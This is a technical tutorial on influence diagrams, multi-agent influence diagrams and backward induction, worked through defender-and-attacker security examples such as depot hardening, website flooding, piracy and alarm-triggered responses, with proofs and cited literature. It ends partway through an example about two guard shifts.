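# Solving sequential defender and attacker problems with influence diagrams and backward induction

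## What an influence diagram shows

An influence diagram is a graph that represents a decision problem under uncertainty. Its nodes stand for choices, chance events and the results the decision-maker cares about. Arrows between the nodes show what affects what, and what the decision-maker knows when choosing. Decision analysts devised these diagrams in the 1970s for problems with one decision-maker. Security researchers later used them for problems with an adversary, in which a defender chooses some protection, an attacker sees part of it and chooses whether and how to attack, and the defender may then respond. *Computational adversarial risk analysis for general security games* (Camacho, Naveiro and Rios Insua, 2025) describes earlier work that modelled piracy, cyber-security and the online surveillance of terrorists as contests between a defender and an attacker.

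The usual way to solve such a problem is backward induction. The analyst starts at the last decision and finds the best choice for every situation that might have arisen, then moves to the decision before it, treats the later choices as fixed, and continues back to the first. Whether this yields the best overall plan depends largely on who knows what at each decision, which the arrows show.

### Nodes and arrows

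Suppose a defender holds a supply depot and can harden it in advance, at a cost. An attack may then come and may do damage. The defender sees what has happened and decides whether to send a rescue team. The figures below are illustrative. They measure utility, a single scale on which the defender compares outcomes, and losses are negative.

| Node | Kind | Arrows come from | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
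| Harden | decision | none | harden the depot or leave it |
| Attack | chance | Harden | probability 0.5 if left, 0.25 if hardened |
| Damage | chance | Harden, Attack | after an attack, probability 0.8 if left, 0.4 if hardened; otherwise 0 |
| Rescue | decision | Harden, Attack, Damage | send the team or hold it back |
| Protection cost | utility | Harden | −10 if hardened, 0 if left |
| Loss | utility | Damage, Rescue | damage: −100 without rescue, −60 with it; no damage: 0 without rescue, −20 with it |

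In an influence diagram, squares represent decisions and circles or ovals represent chance events. Utilities may be diamonds, hexagons or octagons, depending on the author.

Attack is a chance node in this table, although somebody presumably decides on it, because another person's choice is an uncertainty for the defender. Shachter's *Model Building with Belief Networks and Influence Diagrams* treats a medical screening test in the same way. Treatment is a decision node if the analyst is advising the patient, but a chance node if the analyst is advising the provider who offers the test, because somebody else will choose the treatment.

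The meaning of an arrow depends on the kind of node it points to. A node's parents are the nodes that have arrows pointing to it. An arrow into a chance node means that the node's probabilities may depend on the parent's value. A conditional probability table lists these probabilities, with one row for each combination of the parents' values, and each row sums to 1. Damage has two parents with two values each, so its table has four rows, and the probability of damage is 0 in the two rows without an attack. An arrow into a utility node means that the utility is a function of the parent's value. No arrow leaves a utility node, and total utility is the sum over all the utility nodes.

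An arrow into a decision node, called an information arc, means that the decision-maker knows the parent's value when choosing and can act on it. It does not mean that the parent causes the choice. Shachter warns against reading the diagram as a flow chart or as a picture of what a decision "depends upon". Everything in the diagram bears on a good decision at Rescue, even the loss figures, which have no arrow into Rescue.

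The diagram has no arrow from Attack to Loss, which amounts to assuming that an attack affects the defender's loss only through the damage it does. Including an arrow is a much weaker assumption, since it only allows for a dependence that the numbers may or may not contain.

The arrows in an influence diagram may never form a loop. For example, an arrow from Rescue back to Damage, drawn to show that rescue reduces damage, would make the damage depend on a choice the defender makes only after seeing the damage. Splitting the variable by time avoids the loop, so the table above has Damage for what the attack did and Loss for what the defender finally suffers.

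### Decision rules, strategies and expected utility

A decision rule gives a choice at one decision node for every combination of things the decision-maker may know there. Harden has no parents, so its rule is a single choice. Rescue has three parents with two values each, so its rule has eight entries, and there are 2⁸ = 256 ways to fill them in. Two of the eight entries are for damage without an attack, which never occurs. A strategy is one decision rule for each of the decision-maker's nodes, so the defender has 2 × 256 = 512 strategies. A rule may give probabilities for the choices instead of a single choice.

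Terminology varies between authors. Lauritzen and Nilsson, in *Representing and Solving Decision Problems with Limited Information*, call a decision rule a policy, while Hammond, Fox and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning about Causality in Games*, reserve "policy" for one player's whole set of decision rules.

Once the strategy is fixed, every node has a probability table, and the product of the tables gives the joint distribution, meaning the probability of each complete course of events. Write h, a, d and r for the values of Harden, Attack, Damage and Rescue, and δ for the decision rules:

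P(h, a, d, r) = δ₁(h) × P(a | h) × P(d | h, a) × δ₂(r | h, a, d)

The expected utility of the strategy is the sum, over all courses of events, of this probability times the total utility:

EU(δ) = Σ P(h, a, d, r) × [Cost(h) + Loss(d, r)]

Under the strategy "harden, and send the team only if there is damage", three outcomes have positive probability. There is no attack, with probability 0.75 and utility −10. An attack fails, with probability 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.15 and utility −10. An attack does damage, with probability 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.10 and utility −10 − 60 = −70. The expected utility is −7.5 − 1.5 − 7 = −16. The same rescue rule with an unhardened depot gives 0.4 × (−60) = −24, so hardening is the better choice on these figures.

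The same calculation also gives the value of an information arc. If the arrows from Attack and Damage into Rescue are removed, the defender must decide whether to send the team without knowing if there has been an attack or any damage. Its best policy is then to harden and never send the team, which gives −20. Now suppose an alarm sounds with probability 0.9 if there is damage and 0.1 if there is none, and an arrow runs from the alarm to Rescue. Hardening, then sending the team only if the alarm sounds, gives −18.2. The original arrows give −16. The alarm is therefore worth 1.8 to the defender, and observing Attack and Damage directly is worth 4. Shachter notes that a free observation can never make the decision-maker worse off, because the decision-maker can ignore it. This assumes that nobody else changes their behaviour because of what the decision-maker knows.

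### Perfect recall and the order of decisions

A decision-maker has perfect recall, or "no forgetting", if at each decision it knows all its own earlier choices and everything it knew when making them. In the diagram, every earlier decision and all of its parents must also be parents of each later decision. The condition makes sense only if the decisions have a single order in time. If two of the defender's rescue teams act at the same moment at different depots without radio contact, their decisions have no such order. The defender then lacks perfect recall, even though no individual has forgotten anything.

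Detwarasiti and Shachter (2005), in *Influence Diagrams for Team Decision Analysis*, treat perfect recall as a requirement of rationality for a single decision-maker. They point out that backward induction then gives the best overall strategy, but that it may not do so for teams that share information incompletely.

Published diagrams follow two conventions for information arrows. Shachter assumes no forgetting throughout and leaves out any arrow that a reader could infer from that assumption. Lauritzen and Nilsson draw every information arrow, so a missing one means that the decision-maker does not know the value or does not use it. Suppose a published version of the depot diagram had no arrow from Harden to Rescue. Under Shachter's convention, the defender still knows at the rescue stage whether it hardened the depot. Under Lauritzen and Nilsson's, it acts without that knowledge, which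 is a different problem and may have a different answer.

### The same problem as a decision tree

A decision tree shows the same problem as a branching sequence of events, with one path for each complete history. For the depot, the order is Harden, Attack, Damage, Rescue. With two branches at every point, the tree has 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 = 30 branches and 16 end points, while the influence diagram has six nodes and nine arrows. If the same four steps repeat over three rounds, the tree has 16³ = 4,096 end points, while the diagram needs about eighteen nodes.

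That comparison slightly overstates the diagram's advantage, because a compact diagram can still require a large calculation. Under perfect recall, the last Rescue decision in the three-round problem has eleven parents, so its decision rule has 2¹¹ = 2,048 entries. Lauritzen and Nilsson describe a problem of this kind, deciding each month whether to treat a pig that may be ill, and call the work of finding the best strategy "forbidding" when the problem covers many months.

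Trees and influence diagrams also differ in the order in which the analyst has to supply the probabilities. In a tree, whatever the decision-maker sees before choosing must come before the choice, and whatever it does not see must come after. In the version with the alarm, the natural estimates are the chance of damage and the chance that the alarm sounds given damage. The tree needs the alarm before Rescue and the damage after it, so the analyst must first reverse the probabilities with Bayes' rule. For a hardened depot the chance of damage is 0.1, so the alarm sounds with probability 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18, and the chance of damage given an alarm is 0.09 / 0.18 = 0.5. For an unhardened depot it is 0.36 / 0.42, or about 0.86. The diagram uses the original estimates, with an arrow from Damage to Alarm and another from Alarm to Rescue, and the solving method does the reversal.

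Trees work better than influence diagrams for asymmetric problems, where different choices or events lead to very different futures. In the depot problem there can be no damage without an attack, and a rescue without damage is a waste. The tree omits those branches, which leaves 14 branches and 8 end points. The diagram cannot omit them, so its tables have rows for impossible cases and its Rescue node includes a choice even when there is nothing to rescue. Two such rows are only a nuisance, but the tables can fill up with them when each type of attack has its own set of countermeasures. Many analysts prefer trees for highly asymmetric problems, according to *Structuring conditional relationships in influence diagrams* (1993). In *A Comparison of Graphical Techniques for Asymmetric Decision Problems*, Bielza and Shenoy applied trees, influence diagrams and two other kinds of graph to one asymmetric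 reactor problem and found strengths, weaknesses and open issues in each.

### Terms from game theory

When the attacker has its own aims and reacts to the defender, the problem is a game. A *player* is a decision-maker with its own decisions and utilities, such as a person, an army or a company.

A *best response* is a strategy that maximizes a player's expected utility, given the other players' strategies. In a *Nash equilibrium*, every player's strategy is a best response to the others, so no player gains by changing only its own strategy. Both players may still prefer another outcome that neither can reach alone.

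A *mixed*, or randomised, choice assigns probabilities to the alternatives. Suppose one guard must cover two equally valuable gates, and an attacker will try one of them without seeing where the guard stands. If the guard is more likely to stand at the north gate, the attacker does best to try the south gate, and the guard would then do better to move south. In the only equilibrium, each side picks each gate with probability one half.

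An *information set* is a group of points in a tree that a player cannot tell apart when choosing. Detwarasiti and Shachter give an example from a shipbuilding firm. A dock supervisor decides whether to move equipment between two docks, and then a West manager and an East manager each receive a private price offer for a ship and accept or reject it. The tree has 32 end points. The East manager knows the supervisor's decision and the East price, but not the West price or the West manager's answer, so her sixteen decision points fall into four information sets of four. She must make the same choice at all four points in a set. The tree joins these points with dashed lines. The influence diagram needs no extra notation, because the missing arrows from the West price and the West manager's answer to her decision show that she does not know them.

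### Where the diagrams came from

The decision analysts Ronald Howard and James Matheson date the invention of the influence diagram to the mid-1970s. In a retrospective, Howard and Matheson (2005) describe it as a replacement for awkward work with two separate sets of trees, one for decisions and one for nature's probabilities. Their original account, a 1981 technical report, had no archival publication and was hard to find until the journal *Decision Analysis* printed it in 2005 (Horvitz, 2005, *From the Guest Editor*).

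At first, analysts drew an influence diagram, converted it to a tree and solved the tree. In *Evaluating Influence Diagrams*, Shachter (1986) published an algorithm that works directly on the diagram to find the best strategy for one decision-maker. Camacho and colleagues report that Shachter also named diagrams with several decision-makers as a major open problem. Koller and Milch (2003) solved part of this problem with an algorithm that computes Nash equilibria when the players know each other's aims and beliefs. González-Ortega and colleagues (2019) followed with a method that advises one player who has to guess at the opponent's aims and beliefs. Both methods cover problems with a finite number of alternatives. Camacho and colleagues present their own method, which also handles continuous alternatives, as the first general solution.

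## Putting a defender and an attacker in one diagram

In the depot diagram, Attack was a chance node with probabilities that the analyst supplied. But an attacker with its own aims weighs what it would gain from an attack against what it would lose, and the defender's choices can change that comparison. To represent this, the analyst makes Attack the attacker's decision node and gives the attacker its own utility nodes.

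### The definition

A multi-agent influence diagram (MAID) is an influence diagram in which every decision node and every utility node belongs to a named player. Chance nodes have no owner. *Equilibrium Refinements for Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2021) defines a MAID as a triple (N, V, E), where N is the set of players, V is the set of nodes and E is the set of arrows.

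The graph specifies only the structure of the problem. Hammond and colleagues distinguish this diagram from a multi-agent influence *model*, which also includes the probability tables and utility functions. Koller and Milch did not make this distinction when they introduced the diagrams.

As with a single decision-maker, a decision node that has its rule behaves like a chance node with the same parents. When every decision node has a rule, each player has an expected utility:

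EUᵢ(δ) = Σ P(course of events | δ) × [sum of player i's own utility nodes]

Here δ contains the rules of all the players, so each player's result depends on what the others do.

Security researchers mostly use the two-player form, the bi-agent influence diagram (BAID). *Adversarial Risk Analysis (Overview)* (Banks, Gallego and colleagues, 2020) uses white nodes for what concerns only the defender, grey nodes for what concerns only the attacker, and striped nodes for chance events that matter to both. Other authors use different shadings.

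The two forms also differ in how many probability tables a chance node can have. A chance node in a MAID has one table, which both players accept. Banks and colleagues work in adversarial risk analysis (ARA), which advises one player and treats the opponent's choice as uncertain. Their striped node can have two tables, one for the defender's estimate of how likely an attack is to succeed and one for the attacker's, because the two may well disagree.

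### The running example

*A Bayesian-network-based cybersecurity adversarial risk analysis framework with numerical examples* (Wang and Neil, 2021) gives a small problem whose figures replace the depot's from here on. A defender decides whether to harden an information asset. An attacker sees the choice and decides whether to attack. Hardening costs the defender 100. An attack costs the attacker 100 and succeeds with probability 0.8 if the asset is not hardened and 0.2 if it is. A successful attack gives the attacker 200 and costs the defender 200. A defender that hardens and still suffers a successful attack bears both costs and ends at −300.

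Wang and Neil's problem stops there. The Respond node below is an addition, with an illustrative cost of 30. Once an attack has begun, but before it has succeeded or failed, the defender can pay this cost for a response that halves the attack's chance of success.

| Node | Owner and kind | Arrows come from | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harden | defender, decision | none | harden or leave |
| Attack | attacker, decision | Harden | attack or stay away |
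| Respond | defender, decision | Harden, Attack | respond or hold back |
| Success | chance | Harden, Attack, Respond | probabilities in the next table |
| Hardening cost | defender, utility | Harden | −100 if hardened |
| Response cost | defender, utility | Respond | −30 if the defender responds |
| Loss | defender, utility | Success | −200 if the attack succeeds |
| Attack cost | attacker, utility | Attack | −100 if it attacks |
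| Gain | attacker, utility | Success | 200 if the attack succeeds |

Three yes-or-no decisions give eight combinations. The last two columns average over success and failure.

| Harden | Attack | Respond | Chance of success | Defender's expected utility | Attacker's expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | no | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| no | no | yes | 0 | −30 | 0 |
| no | yes | no | 0.8 | −160 | 60 |
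| no | yes | yes | 0.4 | −110 | −20 |
| yes | no | no | 0 | −100 | 0 |
| yes | no | yes | 0 | −130 | 0 |
| yes | yes | no | 0.2 | −140 | −60 |
| yes | yes | yes | 0.1 | −150 | −80 |

If the attacker attacks an unhardened asset and the defender does not respond, the defender expects 0.8 × (−200) = −160 and the attacker expects 0.8 × 200 − 100 = 60. The two columns are on separate scales, and the method does not require one side's gain to equal the other's loss.

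### Two one-sided diagrams

A joint diagram contains two ordinary decision problems, one for each player. To extract the defender's problem, the analyst turns each of the attacker's decision nodes into a chance node, keeps the arrows into it, and deletes the attacker's utility nodes. The result is an influence diagram for a single decision-maker. In the example, it has two decisions (Harden and Respond), two chance nodes (Attack and Success) and the defender's three utility nodes.

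The arrow from Harden to Attack is still there, but its meaning differs between the two diagrams. In the joint diagram it is an information arc, so the attacker sees whether the defender has hardened the asset. In the defender's diagram it means that the probability of an attack may depend on hardening. It had the same meaning in the depot diagram, so that diagram was already the defender's half of a larger one.

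Similarly, in the attacker's diagram, Harden and Respond become chance nodes, the defender's utility nodes are removed, and Attack is the only decision left. The attacker needs a probability for each response, given the events before it. Formally, the diagram also needs a probability that the defender hardens. Wang and Neil set this at one half, but the value does not affect the best attack because the attacker sees what the defender did.

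Each converted node needs a table, and the methods differ in where they get it. Standard game theory uses the opponent's best rule, assuming that both sides know each other's utilities and probabilities. In ARA, the defender solves the attacker's diagram many times with uncertain inputs and uses the resulting spread of attacks as a forecast. Rios and Rios Insua, in *Adversarial Risk Analysis for Counterterrorism Modeling*, draw all three diagrams (the joint one and both halves) for each problem they treat. They also point out that the attacker's half contains a forecast of the defender, which may depend on what the attacker thinks the defender expects, and so on. They stop this regress where the defender has no more information to add.

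### The standard patterns

Most security diagrams are built from a few patterns, which differ in their information arcs. In the table, D is a defence, A an attack, S the outcome, and V something that only the defender knows.

| Pattern | Information arcs |
|---|---|
| Simultaneous moves | none between D and A |
| Defend, then attack | D → A |
| Attack, then defend | A → D, or an arrow to D from some trace of the attack |
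| Defend, attack, defend | D₁ → A and D₁ → D₂, with A → D₂, S → D₂ or both |
| Defence with private information | V → D and D → A, but not V → A |

**Simultaneous moves.** Moves are simultaneous if each player chooses without knowing the other's choice, even if one acts weeks earlier. Rios and Rios Insua use the example of undercover marshals on aircraft, whose presence hijackers cannot detect in advance. The defender estimates a 0.75 probability of a hijacking attempt. An attempt succeeds with probability 0.1 if marshals are on board and 0.8 if not. Expected utility is 74.0 with marshals and 45.9 without. Both calculations use 0.75 because the diagram has no arrow from the marshals decision to the attack. If the defender announced which flights had marshals, it would have to add that arrow and estimate the probability of an attempt separately for flights with and without marshals.

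Game theorists call a **defend-then-attack** problem a Stackelberg game. Wang and Neil apply it to a company whose competitor may flood its website with traffic. The company buys protection of 0, 2, 5, 10 or 100 gigabits per second. The competitor sees the level of protection and chooses how many days of the month to attack, from 0 to 30. Wang and Neil think this order of moves fits most cyber-security problems better than simultaneous moves, since defenders usually put their protection in place first to deter and prevent attacks.

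In some problems the attacker moves first. For example, an opponent may alter data before a classifier, such as a spam filter, receives them. *Adversarial classification* (2018) models this with a BAID in which the attack changes an item's true features into the features that the classifier observes. An information arc runs to the classifier's decision from the altered data but not from the attack itself, so the classifier has to allow for possible tampering.

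Sevillano, Rios Insua and Rios (2012), in *Adversarial Risk Analysis*, solve a defend-attack-defend problem for the owner of a tuna ship that has to pass Somalia. The owner can do nothing, hire one armed guard, hire two, or go round the Cape of Good Hope for an extra €0.5 million. The pirates see the protection and decide whether to attack. If they capture the ship, the owner can refuse to act, pay a ransom of €2.3 million or call in the navy. The best plan is to hire one guard and pay the ransom if the pirates take the ship, except at the highest of the three levels of risk aversion tried, where the owner should take the Cape route.

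The pirates' half of this problem includes three other ships they could attack instead, which the owner's half leaves out. These ships matter to the owner only because they make the owner's ship a less likely target. With them included, the forecast chance of an attack is about 0.19 if the owner's ship is unguarded and 0.02 if it has one guard.

Published versions of this pattern differ in which arrows enter the last decision. In Rios and Rios Insua, the defender sees its own first move and the outcome before responding. In Wang and Neil, it sees its first move and the attack. In Banks and colleagues, it sees all three. This difference often does not matter. If the attack affects the defender only through the outcome, as in Rios and Rios Insua's model, a defender that knows the outcome gains nothing from also knowing the attack. In Wang and Neil's model, part of the outcome is still undetermined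 when the defender responds, so the defender needs to know how strong the attack is. The running example follows Wang and Neil's arrangement.

**Defence with private information.** Rios and Rios Insua describe a defender with resources split between two sites. The attacker knows the total but not the split. The defender may move some resources between the sites, and the attacker sees the move. The chance that an attack fails equals the share of resources at the site it hits. Suppose the split is even, and the defender believes that the attacker overestimates the share at Site 1. The defender's best move is to shift 15% of the total from Site 1 to Site 2. The attacker then chooses Site 2 with probability 0.94, although it is now better defended, and the chance that the attack fails rises from 0.5 to about 0.63.

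A larger shift would backfire, because the attacker would conclude that Site 1 is now the weak one. In the attacker's half of the diagram, the arrow from V to D is a probabilistic dependence, so the attacker can use Bayes' rule to infer something about V from the move it has seen. The same arcs occur outside security, as in Hammond and colleagues' example of a job applicant who knows whether he or she is hard-working and a hiring algorithm that observes only whether the applicant went to university.

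Longer problems combine these patterns. Wang and Neil model a working week with protection decisions on Monday, Wednesday and Friday and attack decisions on Tuesday and Thursday. Each decision has three options and each player sees all earlier decisions, so the table for Friday's decision has 3⁵ = 243 entries. *Adversarial risk analysis for bi-agent influence diagrams* (González-Ortega, Ríos Insua and Cano, 2019) treats general diagrams in which some moves are simultaneous and others are sequential.

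### Common drawing errors

In the running example without the response, deleting the information arc from Harden to Attack makes the moves simultaneous, so hardening can no longer deter the attacker. If the attack comes with some probability p whatever the defender does, the defender's expected payoff is −100 − 40p with hardening and −160p without it, so hardening is better only if p is above 5/6. With the arc in place, a rational attacker that sees the hardening stays away, because it would lose 60 on average by attacking.

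The arrows into Respond matter as well. Without the arrow from Attack, the defender must either pay for a response whether or not an attack occurs or never respond. Without the arrow from Harden, the defender must choose the same response for a hardened and an unhardened asset, even though a response costs 30 in both cases and saves an average of 80 if the asset is unhardened but only 20 if it is hardened. The no-forgetting assumption implies the arrow from Harden to Respond, because the defender makes both decisions. It never implies an arrow from one player's decision to the other's, so the analyst must always draw those.

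**Confusing seeing a move with seeing its effects.** Defenders often learn whether something has broken without learning what the attacker did. Suppose an attacker attacks a hardened asset half the time, and an attack fails with probability 0.8 when the defender does not respond. Without a response, the probability of no damage is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.9, of which 0.4 comes from failed attacks. A defender who sees no damage should therefore put the chance of an attempted attack at about 0.44. An arrow from Attack to the defender's decision would wrongly treat the defender as certain whether an attack occurred.

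In Wang and Neil's working-week example, an arrow runs from Tuesday's attack to the defender's decision on Wednesday if the defender can see the attack. If the defender learns only whether the attack succeeded, the arrow runs from Tuesday's outcome instead. *A Graphical Adversarial Risk Analysis Model for Oil and Gas Drilling Cybersecurity* (2014) separates the attacker's decision to attack from the attack as an event, and lets the drilling company respond to the event. It explicitly assumes, for simplicity, that the company always detects the attack. If detection is doubtful, the diagram needs an alarm node between the attack and the response.

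The same care applies to what the attacker sees. A fence is visible from the road, while staff training usually is not.

**Treating the attacker as seeing the rule when it sees only the choice.** An information arc from a decision node transmits the choice the player made, not the decision rule, which gives the probabilities behind that choice. The difference matters when a player randomises. Suppose, again without the response, that the defender hardens with probability 0.55. An attacker that knows this probability but cannot see the choice expects 0.45 × 60 − 0.55 × 60 = −6 from attacking, so it stays away, and the defender's expected utility is −55. An attacker that sees the choice attacks whenever the asset is unhardened. The defender's expected utility is then 0.55 × (−100) + 0.45 × (−160) = −127, which is worse than the −100 it gets by always hardening. An analyst who draws D → A but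 calculates as if the attacker were reacting to the 0.55 will report the defender's expected utility as −55 instead of −127.

The same mistake is easy to make with Respond. The attacker moves before the response and may predict it, but in the diagram the attacker does not observe the rule the defender will use. If the defender can commit to a rule and make it public, that commitment is a separate move and needs its own decision node, with the possible rules as its values and an arrow to Attack.

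## Solving one decision-maker's diagram from the last decision to the first

Backward induction solves the defender's half of a joint diagram exactly, provided the defender has perfect recall and wants to maximise expected utility.

### An alarm at a fixed attack rate

Suppose the asset in the running example is not hardened, and an attack occurs with probability 0.375 whatever the defender does. The defender cannot see the attack, but knows whether an alarm has sounded when deciding whether to respond. The alarm sounds in 90% of attacks and in 10% of periods without an attack. The costs and chances of success are the same as in the running example. The diagram has arrows from Attack to Alarm, from Alarm to Respond, and from Attack and Respond to Success.

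During an attack, the defender expects −110 if it responds and −160 if it holds back. In a quiet period, the figures are −30 and 0. If p is the probability of an attack given what the defender knows, the expected value is −30 − 80p for responding and −160p for holding back, so responding is better when p is above 0.375. The attack rate is also 0.375, so a defender without an alarm expects −60 either way.

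Whether the alarm sounds changes p, the probability of an attack. The alarm sounds with probability 0.375 × 0.9 + 0.625 × 0.1 = 0.4, and Bayes' rule gives p when it sounds and when it stays silent.

| Situation | Probability | Chance of attack | Respond | Hold back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 0.4 | 0.3375 / 0.4 ≈ 0.844 | −97.5 | −135 |
| Silence | 0.6 | 0.0375 / 0.6 = 0.0625 | −35 | −10 |

The defender's best rule is to respond only when the alarm sounds. This rule has an expected value of 0.4 × (−97.5) + 0.6 × (−10) = −45, compared with −60 without the alarm, so the alarm is worth 15. A perfect detector would let the defender respond to every attack and to nothing else, for an expected value of 0.375 × (−110) = −41.25. The imperfect alarm therefore gives 15/18.75, or four-fifths, of the benefit of a perfect one.

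### The recursion

The same calculation works for any number of decisions. Jensen, Jensen and Dittmer (1994), in *From Influence Diagrams to Junction Trees*, put the variables in order of time: what the decision-maker sees before its first decision, that decision, what it sees before the next one, and so on, with everything it never sees at the end. Write h for a history, meaning everything the decision-maker knows at decision k, including its own earlier choices. Write d for its choice and o for what it observes before decision k + 1. The value of a history is then

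V_k(h) = max over d of Σ_o P(o | h, d) × V_{k+1}(h, d, o)

After the last decision, o covers all the events the decision-maker has not seen, and V_{k+1} is the total utility. In the alarm problem there is one decision, h is either "alarm" or "silence", and o covers Attack and Success. The two values of V₁ are −97.5 and −10, and their probability-weighted average is −45.

Jensen and colleagues impose one restriction, that a decision cannot affect anything the decision-maker has already observed. Without this restriction, the probability of o at one step could depend on choices the decision-maker has yet to make, and the recursion would not be well defined.

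### Why maximising and averaging cannot change places

The recursion alternates between maximising over choices and averaging over events. Two averages can change places, and so can two maximisations, but an average and a maximisation generally cannot. In the alarm problem, each position of the choice in the sequence gives a different answer.

| Order, from the outermost operation to the innermost | What the defender knows when choosing | Value |
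|---|---|---|
| choose, average over Alarm, average over Attack | nothing | −60 |
| average over Alarm, choose, average over Attack | the alarm | −45 |
| average over Alarm, average over Attack, choose | the alarm and the attack | −41.25 |

When the maximisation is inside an average, the choice can differ for each value of the averaged variable, which is possible only if the decision-maker knows that value when choosing. Moving the maximisation inside the average can never lower the result, because the best choice for each value is at least as good as any single choice for all of them.

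The information arcs therefore determine the order of the calculation. The analyst averages over everything the decision-maker never learns, maximises over the last decision, averages over what the decision-maker learned just before it, and continues in this way back to the start. The analyst can average over the events within one block in any order, and faster methods take advantage of this.

### Removing nodes and reversing arrows

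Shachter's 1986 algorithm carries out these steps on the diagram itself, removing one node at a time without changing the maximum expected utility. *A New Method for Influence Diagram Evaluation* (Qi and Poole, 1993) describes the algorithm's four operations for a diagram with a single utility node.

- **Removing a barren node.** A chance or decision node without children affects nothing, so it can go, along with the arrows into it. A log of past alarms that nobody reads is an example.
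- **Removing a chance node.** If the node's only child is the utility node, the algorithm replaces the utility by its average over the node's values. The utility node inherits the chance node's parents.
- **Removing a decision node.** This applies to the last decision, when its only child is the utility node and the decision-maker knows all the utility node's other parents. The algorithm keeps the highest utility in each situation and records the choice that gives it. These recorded choices form the decision rule.
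- **Reversing an arrow.** An arrow from one chance node to another can be turned round if no other directed path leads from the first to the second. Each node inherits the other's parents, and Bayes' rule supplies the new probabilities.

To solve the alarm problem this way, the analyst first merges the response cost and the loss into one utility node whose parents are Respond and Success.

1. Success has only the utility node as a child. Averaging over it leaves a utility that depends on Attack and Respond: −110, −160, −30 and 0.
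2. Attack has two children, Alarm and the utility node, so it cannot go yet. Reversing the arrow from Attack to Alarm gives Alarm a probability of 0.4, and gives Attack a probability of 0.844 after an alarm and 0.0625 after silence.
3. Averaging over Attack leaves a utility that depends on Alarm and Respond: −97.5, −135, −35 and −10.
4. Maximising over Respond leaves −97.5 for an alarm and −10 for silence, and records the rule "respond only on an alarm".
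5. Averaging over Alarm leaves −45.

Arrow reversal can make the tables larger. Suppose the attack rate also depends on whether it is a weekday, and the alarm's accuracy depends on whether it is raining. With yes-or-no variables, the table for Attack has two rows and the table for Alarm has four. After the reversal, both nodes have weekday and rain as parents, and Attack also has Alarm as a parent, so Alarm still has four rows but Attack has eight.

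Qi and Poole object that methods of this kind cannot skip combinations that never occur. Their alternative converts the diagram into a decision graph and searches it for the best strategy. The search can skip impossible combinations and use rough estimates of value as a guide.

### Junction trees and the cost of a solution

Jensen and colleagues do the same calculation by grouping the variables into overlapping clusters, arranging the clusters in a tree, and passing tables of numbers from the outer clusters to a central one.

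To build the clusters, the analyst joins every pair of variables that have a common child, ignores the directions of the arrows, and deletes the utility nodes and the information arcs. The analyst then eliminates the variables one at a time in an order that the recursion allows. Before eliminating a variable, the analyst joins all its remaining neighbours to each other. The variable and those neighbours form a cluster, unless a larger cluster already contains them. In the resulting tree, called a strong junction tree, any variable that two clusters share also appears in every cluster between them, and variables that the recursion eliminates early lie further from the centre.

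The alarm problem has two clusters. The first contains Attack, Respond and Success. Averaging out Success gives the four numbers −110, −160, −30 and 0, which are passed to the second cluster, containing Alarm, Attack and Respond. The rest of the calculation takes place there.

Alarm and Respond have no link in the starting graph, since the only arrow between them is an information arc. They share a cluster because Attack must be eliminated before Respond, and Attack is a neighbour of both when it is eliminated. If the order were free, the analyst could eliminate Alarm first, in a cluster with only Attack. The order of events can therefore make a decision problem require more computation than a pure probability calculation on the same graph.

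The amount of computation depends mainly on the largest cluster, because a cluster's table has an entry for every combination of its variables' values. A table for ten yes-or-no variables has 1,024 entries, and one for twenty has more than a million. A diagram with hundreds of nodes can take little computation to solve if its clusters stay small. The elimination order determines the size of the clusters, and Jensen and colleagues note that finding the best order is NP-hard, so no known method does it quickly in every case.

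Perfect recall does not always make the clusters large. In a four-decision example from Jensen and colleagues, the decision-maker observes two variables just before its second decision, but one of them carries all the information relevant to that decision. The procedure for building the tree identifies that variable. In the monthly pig-treatment problem, however, the breeder never sees directly whether the pig is ill, so every past test and treatment remains informative. Lauritzen and Nilsson show that all the tests and treatments fall into a single cluster, which grows with every month.

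*On the complexity of solving polytree-shaped limited memory influence diagrams* (Mauá, De Campos and Zaffalon, 2013) points out that the best strategy can be exponentially large in the size of the diagram when the past matters in this way. Any algorithm would then take too long just to write the strategy down.

### Why the result is the best overall plan

If a single decision-maker has perfect recall and wants to maximise expected utility, no strategy, randomised or not, does better than the one backward induction finds.

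To prove this, take any strategy δ and let W_k(h) be the expected utility it gives from history h onwards. The claim is that W_k(h) is never greater than V_k(h). After the last decision both are the total utility, so they are equal. Now assume that the claim holds at decision k + 1. At decision k,

W_k(h) = Σ_d δ(d | h) × Σ_o P(o | h, d) × W_{k+1}(h, d, o)

≤ Σ_d δ(d | h) × Σ_o P(o | h, d) × V_{k+1}(h, d, o)

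≤ max over d of Σ_o P(o | h, d) × V_{k+1}(h, d, o) = V_k(h)

The first inequality replaces each later value with one at least as large. The second holds because a weighted average cannot exceed the largest value being averaged. The claim therefore holds at every decision back to the first. Both inequalities become equalities under the strategy from backward induction, so that strategy reaches the upper bound.

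Perfect recall allows the last decision to be solved first. The history h lists the decision-maker's own earlier choices, so the rule that produced them adds no information and P(o | h, d) does not contain δ. If the decision-maker had forgotten an earlier choice, the probabilities it faced now would depend on the rule it had used for that choice. The solution to the last decision would then depend on an earlier rule that had not yet been chosen.

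Randomising never helps, because it can only produce the weighted average in the second inequality, but it does no harm if the options are tied. For example, at an attack rate of 0.375 without an alarm, responding, holding back and tossing a coin are all worth −60.

Ties do not affect earlier decisions, because those decisions depend only on V_{k+1}, which is the same whichever tied option the decision-maker picks. This holds only when there is one player, because two options that are equal for the defender may be very different for an attacker.

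The proof also shows why the method is fast. The depot problem has 512 strategies, but backward induction compares two options in each of the eight situations at Rescue and two options at Harden, so it calculates only 18 values.

### A plan that no single change can improve

A plan is a local maximum strategy if no change to the decision rule at any single node raises its expected utility. Even with one decision-maker and perfect recall, such a plan may not be the best one, so checking each rule against the rest of the plan is not a sufficient test.

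Suppose an early shift and a late shift each guard one of two servers. They share a single aim, so they count as one decision-maker. The result is worth 10 if both guard server 1, 6 if both guard server 2, and 0 if they guard different servers. The late shift sees which server the early shift chose, so the decision-maker has perfect recall. The late shift has four possible rules for responding to that choice.

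| Late shift's rule | Early shift on server 1 | Early shift on server 2 |
|---|---|---|
| always server 1 | 10 | 0 |
| always server 2 | 0 | 6 |
| match the early shift | 10 | 6 |
| do the opposite | 0 | 0 |

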